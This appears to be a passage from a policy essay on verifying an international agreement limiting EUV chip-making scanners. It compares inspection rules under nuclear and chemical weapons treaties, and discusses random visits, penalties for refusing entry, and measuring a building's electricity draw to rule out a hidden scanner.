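Inspectors should therefore start with checks that take little effort. They could ask the owner for an explanation, compare it with suppliers' records, and visit only if doubts remained. Baker compares this approach to pool testing for a disease, in which a laboratory tests many people's samples together and follows up only on the groups that test positive. A visit could be brief because inspectors would be looking for a machine the size of a school bus. For the same reason, the host could cover smaller equipment and keep its process settings secret.

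A rival might also make false accusations to spy on a fab or disrupt its work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would require at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an on-site inspection. This would discourage frivolous requests, but a state with enough allies on the council could also block a justified one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. That rule would suit scanners better, because the owner of a hidden scanner would need very broad support to stop an inspection.

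No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation. A scanner inspectorate could avoid this problem by inspecting some randomly chosen undeclared sites each year, so that a visit would not imply that anyone suspected the host.

### When a state refuses entry

Under the Additional Protocol, a state that cannot give inspectors access to a location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, for example at an adjacent site. Governments wanted limits on access partly because their constitutions protect private property and privacy.

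The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council if it cannot verify the state's compliance, even without proof of cheating. In practice, Baker finds, it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence. It has also been reluctant to use its older power to demand special inspections. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the IAEA did not carry out a special inspection, and it did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

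States would probably often refuse inspections under a scanner agreement. The Shenzhen laboratory was reportedly classified on national security grounds, and the United States would be equally unwilling to open some of its own sites to Chinese inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess objections based on sovereignty, but acknowledge that they may limit verification before technology does. Wasil and colleagues expect a state's willingness to accept intrusive inspections to depend on how much it distrusts other states and how seriously it takes the risks of advanced AI.

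The agreement could set an automatic penalty for refusing an inspection. Until inspectors got in, the inspectorate could assume that the building held enough scanners to reach the threshold of concern, and deduct 2 million passes a year from the state's allowance. This would work for Taiwan or South Korea, but not for a country with no EUV allowance. The other parties could instead suspend any guaranteed chip deliveries to that country.

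A state with a legitimate military secret could avoid the penalty by offering other evidence. For example, it could let inspectors measure the building's electricity supply from outside, after checking that the site had no generators. An ASML scanner uses 5.5 kilowatt-hours per pass, or about 410 kilowatts at 75 passes an hour. If the whole building drew less than that, inspectors could rule out a scanner running at that pace, though not a prototype or a machine in storage.
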